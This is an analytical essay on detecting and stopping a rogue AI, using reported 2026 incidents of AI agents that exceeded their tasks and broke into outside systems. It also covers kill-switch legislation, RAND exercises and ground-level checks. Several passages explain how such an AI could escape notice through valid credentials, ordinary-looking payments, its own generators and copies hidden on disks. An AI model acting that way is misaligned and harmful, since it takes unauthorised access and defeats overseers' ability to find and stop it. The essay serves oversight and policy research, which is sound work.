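Hugging Face was better at noticing intruders than most of the other organisations that AI agents entered. In June an OpenAI agent got past the controls on an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files but that investigators found no patient records among them. The Australian government has a police force and its own cybersecurity agency, but it learned of the break-in from OpenAI, a foreign company, which knew by August and told the government on 10 September.

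The portal was one of four Australian government sites that OpenAI's agents accessed, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*. iAfrica also reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. None of the three had noticed. Anadolu Agency's report on that disclosure dated the earliest break-in to April, so at least one probably went undetected for about three months. Meta also said that summer that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

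The largest group of such cases came to light on 15 October, when CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, announced that several AI developers had told it about agents that went beyond their assigned tasks and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the agents read business records, including personal data, and that none of the organisations had detected them. A senior official told The Indian Express that the agents belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic (*IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*). Neither company responded to the newspaper.

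One of the Indian victims was an IT services firm in Noida, near Delhi, that did back-office work for an American company. The agents had been working with that company's data and ended up in the Indian firm's systems. The official said the damage was fairly limited because the developers found the activity in internal reviews and alerted the government in time.

The agents in India seem to have used passwords and other access that people had left exposed, without breaking through any defences. That probably explains why nobody noticed, since an intruder with a valid password looks much like an employee. At Hugging Face, the agents attacked a large part of the company's network within a weekend and left a record of thousands of failed attempts. A rogue AI would be harder to notice if it used the same methods as the agents in India.

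Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* argues that an organisation can ban AI from all its computers, still have its records read by someone else's agent, and then depend on outsiders to tell it. In these cases the outsiders were the agents' developers, who had logs of what the agents had done. A rogue AI running on its own servers would have no developer reviewing its logs, so if one had read the records of the victims in India, they might still not know about it.

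ROME, the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency, is the only case in which a cloud company's tools raised the first alarm. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers where researchers were training the agent. The researchers first assumed it was an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or an outside break-in. The alerts kept returning, and the researchers identified the cause only when they compared the times of the alerts with records of the agent's actions.

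This case supports the provider view more than any other, but Alibaba was both the cloud company and the developer, so its staff could match the alerts to the agent's records. A cloud company that rented servers to a stranger would see the same alerts without those records, and would probably conclude that a criminal had stolen the customer's password. It might still suspend the account, which could be enough to cut the agent off, but it would have no reason to warn anyone about a rogue AI or look for other copies.

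People outside large companies can also catch harmful actions by AI agents. In runs by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent's malicious code was rejected by a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a shared program. The maintainer only had to read the code and didn't need to know that an AI had written it. One rejection doesn't show how often other maintainers would do the same.

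### When the agent's owner is unknown

Some attacks in late 2026 more closely resembled what a company would face with a rogue AI, because no developer was there to tell the victim what had happened. In December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent trying to get credentials for Amazon's cloud. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), related attacks got cloud credentials from two other companies.

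Spain's data protection agency learned from a report submitted to it that an AI agent had allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and then reached personal data. The agency is investigating the breach. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as a possible milestone for autonomous attacks.

The security company GreyNoise noticed a much bigger campaign in September. It reported that attackers were using AI to exploit weaknesses in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, and counted at least 440 compromised installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. According to Eurasia Review, the attackers gained full administrator rights at one American high school seven minutes after getting in. People were directing this campaign, so it is not an example of a rogue AI. But it shows that a company observing attacks on many organisations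 can recognise a pattern that a single school would miss.

CERT-In also looked for AI-driven attacks itself and, besides the cases that developers had reported, found criminals using AI agents to attack Indian companies for money. This is the clearest example of a state authority noticing such attacks itself. CERT-In was protecting victims in its own country, which it could do wherever the attackers' machines were. If the AI in the warehouse attacked a bank in Mumbai, India would be the first state able to notice, and the collapse of the host state would make little difference.

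Local authorities would matter more if the AI's victims were in the town, or if it mostly avoided attacking anyone. An AI that rented its computing power honestly and paid its helpers on time would have no victims to report it.

Some attacks do so much damage that they become obvious. David Kennedy, a former US National Security Agency hacker, said on television that AI agents had stolen an unnamed company's data and encrypted its files within 14 minutes. The company noticed about four and a half hours later, when its systems stopped working. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* says nobody has independently verified his account. In any case, a rogue AI trying to survive would have good reason to avoid causing an outage.

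### How long noticing took

The delays ranged from days to months. Hugging Face removed the agents about two and a half days after they first stole secrets. OpenAI's decisive alert came eleven and a half days after its agents regained internet access, and almost eight weeks after their first unauthorised access in May. OpenAI learned of the Medicare case after one to three months, depending on the exact dates in June and August, and then took at least another ten days to tell the Australian government.

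Since each copy takes less than an hour, an AI could send out dozens of copies of itself during even the shortest of these delays. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get test answers, and there is no public sign that they tried to copy their own model out.

A supporter of the provider view can point out that companies noticed and stopped these agents without police help. Governments in well-run countries mostly learned about the incidents from companies. If the police in Canberra or Delhi did so little to detect these agents, losing the police force in a collapsed state may not make similar agents much harder to spot.

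But the companies that noticed were mostly developers and victims. Apart from Alibaba Cloud, no global provider appears to have been the first to raise the alarm. If an AI were running in a warehouse, its developer probably wouldn't be involved, so victims and providers would have to notice it. In most of these cases, they had missed what the agent was doing.

OpenAI says the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but it wasn't using them in the test. If that is right, part of the delay came from a choice that developers can easily change. Better monitoring would help developers stop an AI before it escaped, but would do little to help find one already running elsewhere.

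The known cases also make people seem quicker to notice than they are, because they exclude any case that nobody has noticed yet. Developers found several during reviews that they might not have carried out a year earlier, and there may be others from the same period that nobody has found.

It is hard to say how much we can infer about the town from these delays. The agents whose developers are known were running on machines in functioning states, and none was trying to survive on its own. Someone could end the episode by stopping a test. Nobody had to find a building, question a helper or check a spare disk, so the cases provide almost no evidence about what happens when those steps are necessary. An AI running in the warehouse for a year would have more time to make mistakes than an agent in a few-day test, and it would have to keep buying fuel and paying people. Unlike the agents at OpenAI,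 it would also have a strong reason to make those payments look ordinary.

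## Who can order a company to cut off an AI?

After somebody traces a rogue AI to a cloud account or a satellite dish, a company still has to decide to cut it off. The company may have no legal duty to act, and it may doubt the evidence or want to keep the customer. The view that catching a rogue AI depends on global providers assumes that they will act.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) shows how people can fail to use even the simplest off-switch. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. People walked past him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although anyone could have pressed the marked button beside it. He died ten days later. Perez, a law professor, also describes how somebody can injure people by stopping an escalator for no reason. A satellite operator can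 likewise fail to disconnect a customer's dish when it should, or disconnect one when it shouldn't. It has more reason to hesitate than the passers-by did, because it can't see the danger and it receives money from the customer it suspects.

### Terms, requests and orders

A company can cut off a customer under its own terms of service, at the request of a foreign authority, or because its home state orders it to.

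| Basis | Evidence | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Whatever satisfies the company | The company | Minutes once it decides, but no deadline for deciding |
| Foreign request | Enough to persuade the company or a court in its home state | The company or that court | Hours if the company volunteers, often months if it doesn't |
| Home-state order | Whatever the law behind the order demands | A court or agency in the home state | Possibly hours |

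Cloud contracts usually allow the company to suspend an account that threatens other people's security. The company doesn't have to prove that an AI is using the account, since an ordinary break-in is reason enough. Terms of service are therefore the most useful basis for cutting off an AI when the evidence of who is responsible is weak. Hugging Face relied on a similar right, to defend its own network, when it expelled OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were.

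However, a contract that lets a company suspend a customer doesn't require it to. A company that suspends an innocent customer, such as a hospital, may lose that customer and face a lawsuit, but it usually loses nothing straight away by waiting. SpaceX took more than eight months after the first public appeal to announce that it had cut off the scam compounds in Myanmar.

If the AI attacks a bank in Mumbai from a rented server in Virginia, the Indian police can write to the cloud company, which may help voluntarily. If the company refuses, they generally have to ask the American government to obtain a court order. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for records. Police forces also have emergency contacts in other countries, but they use these mainly to preserve evidence. The town where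 the AI has its warehouse couldn't start this process, because it has no police.

A home state can act much faster. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model, with safeguards against dangerous requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, a less restricted version for a small group of approved organisations. According to an Axios report cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

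Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the way of bypassing Fable's safeguards that had worried the government. Anthropic argued that this method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. If the company was right, cyber-defenders and drug developers went nearly three weeks without a valuable tool, for little benefit. The government hasn't published the order or stated its legal basis, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it was justified.

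A mistaken cut-off can do more harm when the company provides something essential. The closure of al-Barakaat, based on accusations that investigators later failed to confirm, stopped money from reaching Somali families.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The order to Anthropic was an export-control measure. Perez finds that no American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system already running. An executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks from AI agents but doesn't name an official who may stop one. When OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request that month, the government was relying on voluntary agreements.

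Other general powers may not work well against a rogue AI. Sanctions, for example, block the property of named people and organisations. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't sanction certain software behind Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, because nobody could own or control it. The Treasury would probably have a stronger legal case if it sanctioned a person helping the rogue AI, or a front company in that person's name.

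The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some companies that operate an AI system and offer it to others to maintain the ability to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account and shut the whole system down. The requirement would apply only if the computing used to develop the system costs more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

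The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. It would first have to determine that one of the following had happened outside structured testing:

- the AI sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
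- its unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

The loss-of-control trigger is very broad because it requires no damage. The bill partly offsets this by requiring a proportionate response. The possible measures it lists include slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities and moving users to an earlier version.

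A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, so a company that only just met the revenue threshold could lose a year's income from the system in 25 days. The bill provides no compensation for customers who lose a service because of a mistaken order, and no legal protection for a company that cuts somebody off on its own suspicion.

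In the case of the AI in the warehouse, the larger problem is that the bill is written for companies that sell access to advanced models. A cloud company that only rents out a server doesn't seem to operate the AI its customer installs there, and the bill doesn't cover satellite operators or payment firms. If the AI were a stolen copy of a commercial model, the government could order the developer to shut down its own service, but the copy would keep running.

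A company would also have up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is too slow for an AI that can copy itself in under an hour. But after an order, the company would have to preserve the model's parameters and activity records, which could help investigators recognise other copies.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could argue that an attack on another company's live systems is no longer part of a test, but the bill still wouldn't cover the model because OpenAI didn't offer it to anyone. The bill may fit the case poorly because its text was written before Hugging Face announced the attack. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after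 OpenAI admitted its involvement, but the text on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. His prospects have improved because Democrats won both chambers in November and he will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the House. Democrats won at least 259 House seats, according to Lau and colleagues.

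Another proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power is also aimed at developers. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September, would direct a federal standards agency to write guidelines for finding AI agents, tracking them and verifying who built them. The guidelines couldn't force a shutdown, but they might make attribution easier.

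### When no single company can stop it

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" misdescribes the task of stopping an AI agent, which he compares with stopping older technologies. An escalator needs only one button. A chemical plant needs trained operators to shut it down in the right order, because an abrupt stop can cause the accident they want to prevent. A railway needs coordination because halting one train affects the others. Coordination is harder still with AI agents because control is divided among developers, cloud companies, users and others, and a capable agent may work against the people trying to stop it.

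In the warehouse case, if the cloud company closes the AI's account on Monday and the satellite operator waits until Wednesday, the AI has two days to move its money, open accounts elsewhere and send out copies. The companies would do better to act within the same few minutes, but they would first have to share evidence through a channel the AI couldn't read, and somebody would have to set the time. They would also have to agree on when to restore service, because a company that reconnected the AI early could undo the others' work.

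According to Perez, any system for stopping AI has to settle what can technically be stopped, who may order it, what evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts. The last question is easy to overlook. A neighbour who has watched the warehouse for months may know more about it than anyone at the satellite company, but the company has no procedure for deciding whether to believe her.

Perez also had two language models from different developers independently code about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, and he kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. For fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring, somebody usually had the technical means to stop it but no clear legal authority. For physical harms and AI agents, the technical means were mostly missing.

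Most of the incidents didn't involve a rogue AI, so this evidence doesn't measure how often a company would stop one. But the finding about agents weakens the case for relying on new legal powers alone, since a government's order is useless if the company can't carry it out.

Perez therefore wants a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where somebody could halt it. He also wants an emergency power to order infrastructure-level stops, which could reach the companies that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out. Of the forty existing AI governance instruments he surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully sets out how several parties should coordinate a stop.

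### Why the home state matters

Even a perfect American law would bind only companies that the United States can punish. Suppose the AI rents its server from a large American cloud company. The company's staff, bank accounts and most of its customers are in places with working courts, so it would probably obey an order within hours. It might also act without one. People usually have this situation in mind when they say providers can cut off a rogue AI.

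If the server belongs to a Chinese company in China, the US government can only ask for the AI to be cut off. The Chinese government could presumably make the company act just as quickly, and it would have good reason to, since an AI that nobody controls threatens China too. But Chinese officials would have to believe that the accusation was true and not a pretext for disrupting a competitor. They might also want to study the AI before shutting it down. Convincing them would require better evidence than an American company would need to suspend an account, and US officials might be reluctant to reveal how they got it.

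Some hosting firms make a business of ignoring abuse reports. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian firm they accused of supplying servers to criminals who used the LockBit ransomware. Sanctions can't switch off a machine in Russia, but they discourage banks, network carriers and data-centre owners elsewhere from dealing with the firm. The Dutch police were able to take 127 of its servers offline that month because the machines were in Amsterdam.

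The US Treasury sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group, in July 2025. That November it also sanctioned Hypercore, a company registered in Britain, which it said Aeza had used to move its network operations after the first sanctions. Aeza had to change its business arrangements, but it got around those sanctions within four months. A rogue AI could use such a firm to relay its traffic or store a copy of itself. The AI might have more trouble renting AI chips there, because these firms mostly serve customers who need ordinary servers.

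Governments can lose their leverage even if no company defies them. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which senior officials played cabinet members. In the first half, criminals misused a fictional government-backed model, and the officials could pressure the people who ran it. In the second half, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safety limits. Pressuring one developer no longer worked because anyone could download and run the model.

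### What officials found they lacked

RAND, an American research organisation, has also tested how the US government might handle rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest mainly analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior members of the National Security Council and had to recommend to the president what to do.

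The exercise opened with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The organisers asked the players whom they suspected, how the country should respond and how it could prevent further attacks. A week later in the scenario, investigators had attributed the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading around the world and taking over factories. The players then had to decide what to do next.

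The players' response depended largely on who they thought was behind the attack. If China had launched it, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They thought the government couldn't do both. They also noted that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about what the AI was doing.

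The players wanted to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything, but found that the government had little ability to do so. It would need cooperation from the companies that make and run the systems, many of them abroad. The players also lacked a response plan, secure communications that the AI couldn't compromise, and a private channel to Beijing for discussing a rogue AI.

Smith and colleagues gave the players a much larger crisis than one at a single warehouse, and the results are the players' opinions about a fictional event. The exercises also took place before the incidents of 2026, though the Hugging Face break-in supports the players' concern about attribution.

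### Shutting down everything

If governments couldn't get the right companies to act, they might consider measures that don't depend on finding the AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone. Vermeer, who also worked on the RAND exercise, assumes an AI that has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens catastrophe, and he leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

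A government could try to shut down the internet by corrupting the routing information that networks use to direct traffic, disrupting the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, or physically disconnecting important equipment. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown could slow an AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. But the internet has many alternative routes in many countries, so a shutdown is unlikely to be complete, and it would severely disrupt services that people need. An AI on its own servers would also keep running, and the people looking for it would lose most of their means of communication.

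Vermeer is even less enthusiastic about detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. He notes that a building with metal siding and no windows can weaken the field tenfold, so an ordinary metal warehouse might shield the servers better than a clinic would shield its equipment.

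The remaining option, releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI, is speculative, and people could lose control of those programs too. Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable and that governments should coordinate before a crisis.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, explain that shutting down an AI is technically fairly simple if every copy is in a data centre, but is much harder and may be impossible if copies have spread across personal computers. They rate data-centre controls as technically ready to use, but say that monitoring consumer hardware still lacks even working prototypes.

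They add that finding the hardware a rogue AI runs on could be very difficult or effectively impossible. Anyone inside the warehouse could switch off its servers as easily as those in a data centre. But the warehouse isn't on any list of data centres, so a government could send an order to every cloud company in the world without reaching it.

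## Which checks need people on the ground?

Stopping the servers in the warehouse requires going there or blocking the AI's supplies. In a working state, police officers, customs inspectors and electricity engineers do this routinely. When the state collapses, outsiders can do only some of that work from a distance.

### Six checks, from signal to action

A search starts with a reason to suspect a particular building, such as a neighbour's complaint or an address in a payment firm's records. In many countries the police then ask a judge for a warrant. Officers enter, disconnect the machines and take the disks and any phones, keys and delivery notes. Specialists examine the disks for the AI's parameters, which could show what had been running there. Other files might show where the AI had sent copies of itself.

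A satellite image might help somebody find the building, but it doesn't help with the later steps. The closest remote equivalent of a search is for an intelligence agency to hack the servers and delete the model. That requires nobody in the country, but it works only while the machines are online and can't delete copies on disconnected disks. The AI might also be better at computer security than the agency.

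An electricity company can notice a building that uses as much power at three in the morning as at noon, send someone to look, and disconnect it. But even in a well-run country, the company would probably miss the server in the warehouse, which draws about 8 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even a constant load of 100 kilowatts doesn't stand out among a utility's customers, and that cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines have the same flat pattern. The town therefore loses little ability to detect the AI from its power use.

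The town can no longer turn off the power, because the AI has its own generators. Whoever sells it diesel is now best placed to cut the power. The seller knows which customer buys 64 litres every day, but has no duty to tell anyone and doesn't want to lose the customer.

Customs officers compare a shipment's papers with what is in the crate, hold anything that doesn't match, and can seize it. An eight-chip server weighs around 130 kilograms, so a smuggler needs a vehicle, but the server wouldn't attract much attention in a lorry full of generators and air conditioners. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide a very large AI installation more easily in an ordinary industrial building than in a mine or on the sea bed, because equipment can arrive in normal shipments and staff can come and go without raising suspicion.

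Outsiders can do much of the customs check. If the town has no port or airport, its imports cross a neighbouring country first, and officers there can open a crate without the host state's permission. They will miss anything that crosses an unguarded stretch of border or was already in the host state before the collapse.

Licensing would matter if the AI wanted its helpers to make something, such as a toxic chemical or replacement parts. Normally a laboratory or factory applies for a licence, inspectors visit, and suppliers of dangerous materials ask to see the licence before they deliver. If inspectors later find a problem, they can withdraw the licence, and deliveries should stop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version at the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors examine a nuclear facility's design, sometimes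 during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes.

A foreign supplier can still demand a licence from a customer in the town, but nobody there can confirm that the document is genuine. Cloud companies and banks have the same problem when they check identities, because they rely on passports and company registers that some government has to maintain. A cautious supplier could refuse every order from the town, but then the clinic couldn't buy chemicals for its blood tests.

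Questioning starts with a small oddity, such as a neighbour's remark about the lights. A local detective can question two of the AI's helpers separately, compare their stories and go back to the one whose story doesn't make sense. A foreign investigator can phone a helper, but the helper can hang up and risks nothing by lying.

Arresting a helper leaves the AI without someone to refuel the generators, install another dish or carry a disk away. It could hire a replacement, but this takes time and creates another witness. From abroad, a payment company can stop a helper's wages. A foreign prosecutor can also charge him and wait for him to travel, but the charge is little threat to a helper who never leaves the town.

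### Who has to give permission

Researchers have studied similar checks for detecting whether a country is breaking an international AI agreement, rather than for catching a rogue AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes between national technical means, which one state can use to observe another from outside, and methods that require access, such as on-site inspections. Observation from outside can detect large AI facilities and unusual patterns in energy use, hardware imports and payments, but it is weak against deliberate concealment. Inspections give stronger assurance, but states have to agree to them.

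Koopmanschap and Barten specify what several of these methods require. The last column applies them, along with inspection, to the warehouse.

| Method | What it requires | What it would show in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nobody's permission | An ordinary roof |
| Aircraft and drones | Access to the airspace | The same roof and walls in more detail |
| Electricity records | The utility's cooperation | Nothing, because the AI uses generators |
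| Vibration, sound and electromagnetic sensors | Equipment close to the building | Support for a suspicion somebody already has |
| Inspection | Entry to the building | The machines |

Satellites can't detect an object as small as a single server. Aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across and look at a building from the side, but they show only its exterior. A functioning state can refuse to let them in. The town has no air force to keep them out, so the collapse may make aerial photography easier, although a militia might shoot at a drone.

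Sensors near the building can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground. Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search, because somebody has to choose where to put them. At the warehouse, generator noise might also mask the cooling equipment.

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, and that their visits could often replace technical checks that will take years to develop. But inspections require some participation from the country being monitored, and Scher and Thiergart worry most about a well-resourced government that hides its AI projects and may turn inspectors away. In the town, by contrast, inspectors may meet no objection, but nobody can guarantee their safe return.

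People who know about a hidden project can also reveal it. Baker and colleagues think states could set up whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work with less preparation than any other checks. They treat satellite images as a supplement, especially useful alongside inspections of suspicious sites. They add that a violator who spread a project over a huge number of small machines would probably need many accomplices, any of whom might talk.

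Baker and colleagues analyse projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, whereas only half a dozen people work at the warehouse. But they say the value of whistleblowers depends on the accomplices' loyalty as well as their number, and loyalty gives the pursuers an advantage here. Engineers in a secret government programme may believe in it or fear punishment. The warehouse workers have no such tie to the AI and might talk freely to anyone who asked, but they are unlikely to come forward on their own because they think they work for an ordinary firm.

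### The laptop farms

The best-documented example of police finishing what online detection started involves a fraud run by North Korea. The country has trained thousands of IT workers to get remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, and their salaries help fund its government. American companies usually send new remote employees a laptop to use at home. Here, a paid helper in the United States receives the laptop, plugs it in and installs software or a device that lets somebody in China operate it. A home full of these laptops is called a laptop farm.

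The companies' checks on new employees often failed. KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in computer security, hired a software engineer in 2024 after interviewing him four times by video, running a background check and verifying his references. Sjouwerman (2024), in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*, explains that the engineer had used a real American's identity, so the background check found no problems. He had also submitted a stock photograph altered with AI, and the interviewers thought he matched it.

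The scheme also depended on people who could turn up in person. According to The Star's *Firm in US accidentally hires North Korean hacker* (2024), the American whose identity the engineer was using took part in the scheme and took the drug test himself. Someone else collected the laptop from a UPS depot, using an identity card with the right name but a different photograph.

KnowBe4 caught the man through software on the laptop. On the evening of 15 July 2024, the software raised an alert about suspicious activity. When the security team contacted him, he blamed his router, said he couldn't take a call and then stopped replying. The team isolated the laptop about 25 minutes after the first alerts and later gave its data to the FBI.

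Amazon found another such worker because of a delay in his typing. He had been hired through a staffing agency, and heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans* reports that his keystrokes took about 110 milliseconds to arrive, when a few dozen would have been normal. According to eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*, the laptop was in Arizona, and Amazon traced the traffic controlling it to China before ending his access. A check on the laptop's location would have found nothing wrong. Heith Janke, who led the FBI's Phoenix office, similarly said in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Christina Chapman* that companies saw an American internet address in their logs and took it as confirmation.

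An alert of this kind lets a company lock one laptop, but to close the farm, federal agents had to enter people's homes. The US Justice Department announced at the end of June 2025 that agents had searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and seized about 200 computers, 29 financial accounts and 21 fraudulent websites. They searched eight of the sites in October 2024 and the other 21 within one week in June 2025. The June searches produced about 137 laptops, or six or seven per site, far too few for anyone to detect from outside. The announcement doesn't link particular searches to particular companies' alerts.

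Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who has since pleaded guilty, helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies using 68 stolen identities. Each company saw one apparently normal employee and missed the scheme. When agents searched her home in October 2023, they could see that dozens of these employees shared an address. They took more than 90 laptops, and the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that Chapman had labelled each one with the company it came from and the identity its user had adopted.

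Seizing bank accounts achieved less. In a related case in Massachusetts, the 29 accounts that agents seized held only tens of thousands of dollars, although the scheme had brought in more than $5 million. The organisers had already sent much of the money abroad.

Even the searches left a lot unfinished. Chapman had shipped 49 laptops and other devices overseas, including to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. In April 2026 the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reported that two helpers in the Massachusetts case had received prison terms of about nine and eight years. Eight others charged in the case were still at large. The US government offered up to $5 million for information about the finances behind such schemes.

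The FBI was also slow, although it was working in its own country with help from courts, informants and companies. Matthew Knoot ran a laptop farm in Nashville for about 13 months before agents searched his home in August 2023. Afterwards he lied to them and destroyed evidence, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (May 2026). The Massachusetts scheme lasted more than three years. A strong state makes it possible to shut down a rogue AI, but the AI may have plenty of time to act before that happens.

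The comparison with a rogue AI is imperfect because a farm's laptops are only a way into other companies' networks. The North Korean workers who use them stay abroad, so they can start again if the farm is closed. In the warehouse, the AI is on the machines, and a search could remove it if there were no other copies. The helpers' role is much the same in both cases. Someone they have never met pays them to do work that must be done in person, and the authorities can reach them only where they live.

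### When either is enough and when both are needed

How much the collapse matters depends on whether either the providers or the host state can do the job alone, or both are needed. Let p be the chance that the providers do their part, and h the chance that the host state does. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured either chance, and they assume that success on one side doesn't affect success on the other.

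If either side can do the job alone, the AI escapes only when both fail, so the chance of success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − h)

If the job needs both sides, the chance is:

P = p × h

Suppose the providers succeed nine times out of ten, so p = 0.9, and the collapse reduces h from 0.6 to 0.1.

| | Before the collapse (h = 0.6) | After the collapse (h = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Either side is enough | 0.96 | 0.91 |
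| Both sides are needed | 0.54 | 0.09 |

Losing most of the host state's capacity lowers the figure by five percentage points in the top row and by 45 in the bottom row. With these numbers, the drop is nine times as large when the job needs both the state and the companies.

Cutting the warehouse's internet link belongs in the top row. The satellite operator can disable the dish, or a police officer can pull out its cable. Stopping a helper's wages is similar, because a payment company can freeze the money or the police can arrest the person who collects it. These are mostly containment tasks.

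Removing every copy belongs in the bottom row if some copies are on rented servers and others are in the town, because the cloud company has to wipe its disks and somebody has to seize the ones in the warehouse. Tracing the person behind an account often needs both the company and a detective, since the company can supply a helper's name but the detective has to ask the helper who hired him. KnowBe4 could isolate the laptop on its own, but investigators had to find the person who collected it.

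If the only remaining copy is on a disk in a helper's home, the providers' efforts make no difference and P equals h. If there are several such disks, even a working state would often miss at least one. With one disk in each of three homes and an independent 0.6 chance of finding each, the police would find all three only about 22% of the time. That estimate is probably too low, because the first helper they arrested might lead them to the others.

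The assumption of independence is more doubtful in the top row. What matters there is how often providers succeed when the host state has failed, and they may do worse without it. They get tips from local police, and they rely on the host state's passports and registers. Suppose they succeed only half the time without that help. The chance of success is then:

P = h + (1 − h) × 0.5

This falls by 25 points instead of five, from 0.80 to 0.55, as h falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Global providers were rarely the first to notice an AI agent in the incidents of 2026, so 0.5 may not be too pessimistic. The provider view is therefore strongest when the companies already know which account or dish to cut off.

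A single value for h also hides differences between the checks. A port's customs post may keep working for years after the courts have closed, because whoever controls the port wants the revenue. Police questioning can fail much earlier if witnesses stop believing that the police can protect them.

### Sending somebody else

A supporter of the provider view can reply that the people on the ground don't have to work for the host state. Foreign soldiers could enter the warehouse, or a neighbouring country could send its police. If these outsiders could do the local part half the time, the chance of success when both sides are needed would be 0.45, not far below the 0.54 calculated for the host state before its collapse.

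A military team already in the region could perhaps reach the town within a day, but identifying the building and getting a government to approve the raid would take longer. The outsiders would also lack the neighbours and local detectives who helped make h as high as 0.6. A chance of one half therefore seems optimistic unless investigators already have an address.

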